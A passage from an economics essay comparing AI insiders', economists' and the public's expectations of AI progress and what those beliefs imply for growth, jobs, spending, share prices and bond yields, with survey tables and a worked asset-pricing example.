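In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This supports Cunningham's view, since the groups seem to agree about how AI affects jobs but disagree about what it will be able to do. It doesn't contradict Karger and colleagues' results, because they measured disagreement among economists, which can have a different cause from the gap between insiders and everyone else.

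Anthropic sells AI and benefits when customers and investors expect rapid progress, and people who expect AI to transform the economy are probably more likely to work there. Its staff may also know more, because they use the newest models every day. The answers can't show which of these explains the gap.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, describes further limits. The adults came from an online panel that people choose to join. Between 12% and 21% of them answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

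Anthropic also put individual people's answers into its economic model to calculate the growth they imply. It used answers from 1,093 of the staff and from 3,259 of the adults, who were asked about 2030 and answered every question the model requires. The table compares the median result with the growth forecasts people gave when Karger and colleagues asked for them directly.

| Group | Growth people forecast directly, 2025–2029 | Growth implied by their answers about AI, in 2030 |
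|---|---|---|
| Public | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| People who work on AI | 2.5% | 17.1% |

The samples, dates and periods differ, and the second row compares a mixed group of company staff and policy researchers with employees of one company. Those differences could explain part of the gap. But a person can also expect AI to do a quarter of their work without considering what that means for GDP. A modeler who gives households the 5.4% forecast assumes that they have done for themselves the calculation that was done with Anthropic's model, which reintroduces rational expectations through survey data.

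Anthropic's Jack Clark argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 in extreme conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Under the economists' median forecast, real GDP would reach about that level in 2050, although the two figures may not be adjusted for inflation in the same way.

### Growth without jobs

Many Americans expect AI to help the economy but not workers. The polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online between October 1 and 26, 2026 for a new monthly index of attitudes to AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in the Axios article *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that the index stood at 41.8 out of 100, where a score below 50 means that negative answers outweigh positive ones. Only one of its six components, economic growth, had more positive answers than negative ones, by 10 points. Negative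 answers led by 30.4 points on whether AI will create more jobs.

The index measures how many people hold a view, not how large an effect they expect. Someone who expects AI to leave the number of jobs unchanged could reject the statement about jobs as firmly as someone who expects mass unemployment. In Anthropic's August survey, the public similarly expected both productivity gains and harm to workers in exposed jobs, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

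These answers are a problem for models in which a household's expected income rises with expected GDP. Suppose a household expects AI to raise GDP by 10% but thinks all of the gain will go to shareholders. If it owns no shares, it has no reason to spend more, and if it also fears for its job, it has a reason to save. A forecaster who measured only the household's optimism about growth would predict that it will spend more.

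Surveys differ on whether people who use AI worry more about losing jobs to it. Hartley and colleagues found that workers who use AI gave a higher probability of losing their jobs to it than other workers did. In a late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic found that people who use AI least were more worried about job loss. The first survey asked for the probability of losing one's own job, while the second asked about fears of AI more generally. Forecasting job search requires the first kind of answer, and forecasting support for new laws may require the second.

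### Have forecasters erred in one direction?

Nobody can score forecasts for 2030 yet, but economists can check whether people keep revising them in the same direction. If people updated rationally, one revision wouldn't help predict the next. Recent changes in capability forecasts have been upward. A separate February 2026 panel cited by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress a higher chance than their own respondents had. When Anthropic repeated its survey of the public in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

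Both changes are weak evidence that people update too slowly, because they could be rational responses to good news about AI and because they come from comparing different groups of people.

Superforecasters' success on other subjects may not carry over to AI. They built their records mostly on questions about world politics, where past frequencies are a good guide. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, they gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance and slow progress a 45% chance. Economists considered rapid progress more likely and slow progress less likely than superforecasters did.

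Past predictions about AI use and its effect on jobs have been both too high and too low. Highfill and Samuels found that firms first overestimated their own use of AI and then underestimated it. Workers in Aoki and colleagues' experiment expected AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year, which was far too high.

People who are slow to update on AI capabilities need not be equally slow to update on its economic effects. The economists' median growth forecasts are about 2.3% for the slow and moderate scenarios combined and 3.3% for the rapid one. If they raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, their overall forecast would rise only from about 2.5% to 2.8%. The newer surveys are consistent with this, since the February panel's economic forecasts hardly differed from those of Karger and colleagues' respondents, and the growth implied by the public's median answers rose only from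 5.4% in August to 5.6% in September.

The larger risk is that the 3.3% estimate itself is wrong, and nobody can check it until AI is that capable. The estimate is based partly on how long electricity and computers took to raise productivity, but AI may spread faster.

### How disagreement changes prices

When investors disagree, the price of an asset depends on the people who buy it, and their beliefs may be far from the average. Edward Miller made this argument about shares in 1977.

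Suppose AI companies sell 1,000 shares, each of which pays $100 if AI booms and nothing if it doesn't. The buyers are 1,000 investors with $120 each, who care only about the average payoff and can't borrow or bet against the shares. Their estimates of the chance of a boom are spread evenly from 0% to 40%, averaging 20%. If they all put the chance at 20%, a share would cost $20.

But at $20, the more optimistic half of investors would want to spend $60,000 on shares that cost $20,000 in total, so the price rises. It stops at $30, when only the 250 most optimistic investors still want to buy and their $30,000 pays for all the shares. The other 750 hold cash. An economist who took this price as the average belief would get 30%, when the true average is 20%.

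| Situation | Share price |
|---|---|
| Everyone thinks a boom has a 20% chance | $20.00 |
| Beliefs range from 10% to 30% | $25.71 |
| Beliefs range from 0% to 40% | $30.00 |
| Beliefs range from 0% to 40%, and each buyer can borrow another $120 | $34.29 |
| The boom fails, the 250 buyers lose everything, and companies offer 1,000 new shares | $22.50 |

In the last row, the remaining investors' estimates are unchanged, but the price is a quarter lower because the optimists have no money left. In Caballero's model, all investors share one belief, so prices fall only when that belief weakens. When investors disagree, prices can also fall because optimists lose money or can no longer borrow, or because investors come to agree.

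Investors can bet against large listed companies, which brings share prices closer to investors' average belief. They usually can't do this with private companies, so the share prices of private AI developers are more likely to reflect optimists' views.

Many pessimists about AI will buy bonds instead of shares, so share prices may mainly reflect optimists' beliefs while bond yields mainly reflect pessimists'. That would help explain why yields imply little growth even though AI companies raise money easily. In a model with one typical investor, one of these markets has to be mispriced.

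### Whose beliefs to use for each decision

Average beliefs are enough to predict some decisions. In the ten-year spending example, a household that expects the raise and one that doesn't together spend as much as two that each think it has a 50% chance. Average beliefs aren't enough when people make a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to hire or retrain, or choose how much to bet.

| Decision | Whose beliefs matter | Best evidence | Is the average enough? |
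|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | Households, in proportion to their spending | Surveys about people's own future income | Mostly, if they can borrow |
| Building data centers | Managers at a few firms, and the AI companies that order computing power | Spending plans and contracts | No, a few firms dominate |
| Buying AI shares | The most optimistic investors with money | Share prices | No |
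| Buying government bonds | Bond investors | Yields | No |
| Hiring | Executives | Individual firms' survey answers | No |
| Job search and training | Workers and students | Individual answers, enrollment | No |

Economists don't appear in the table because they make few of these decisions. Their forecasts can inform the forecaster's own view of what AI will do, and they may influence central banks. Anthropic's staff don't decide how much their employer spends on computing, but their answers are probably closer to its managers' beliefs than those in any public survey.

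A forecaster who gives each group its own beliefs also has to choose AI's actual effect on the economy, because the groups can't all be right. Suppose investors expect 17.1% growth in 2030, households expect 2.4%, and the economy grows by 5%. Share prices would fall because profits were lower than investors expected, while households with rising pay would spend more than they had planned. The forecast would then depend on how quickly each group noticed its mistake, so each group needs its own rule for updating its beliefs as well as its own starting belief.
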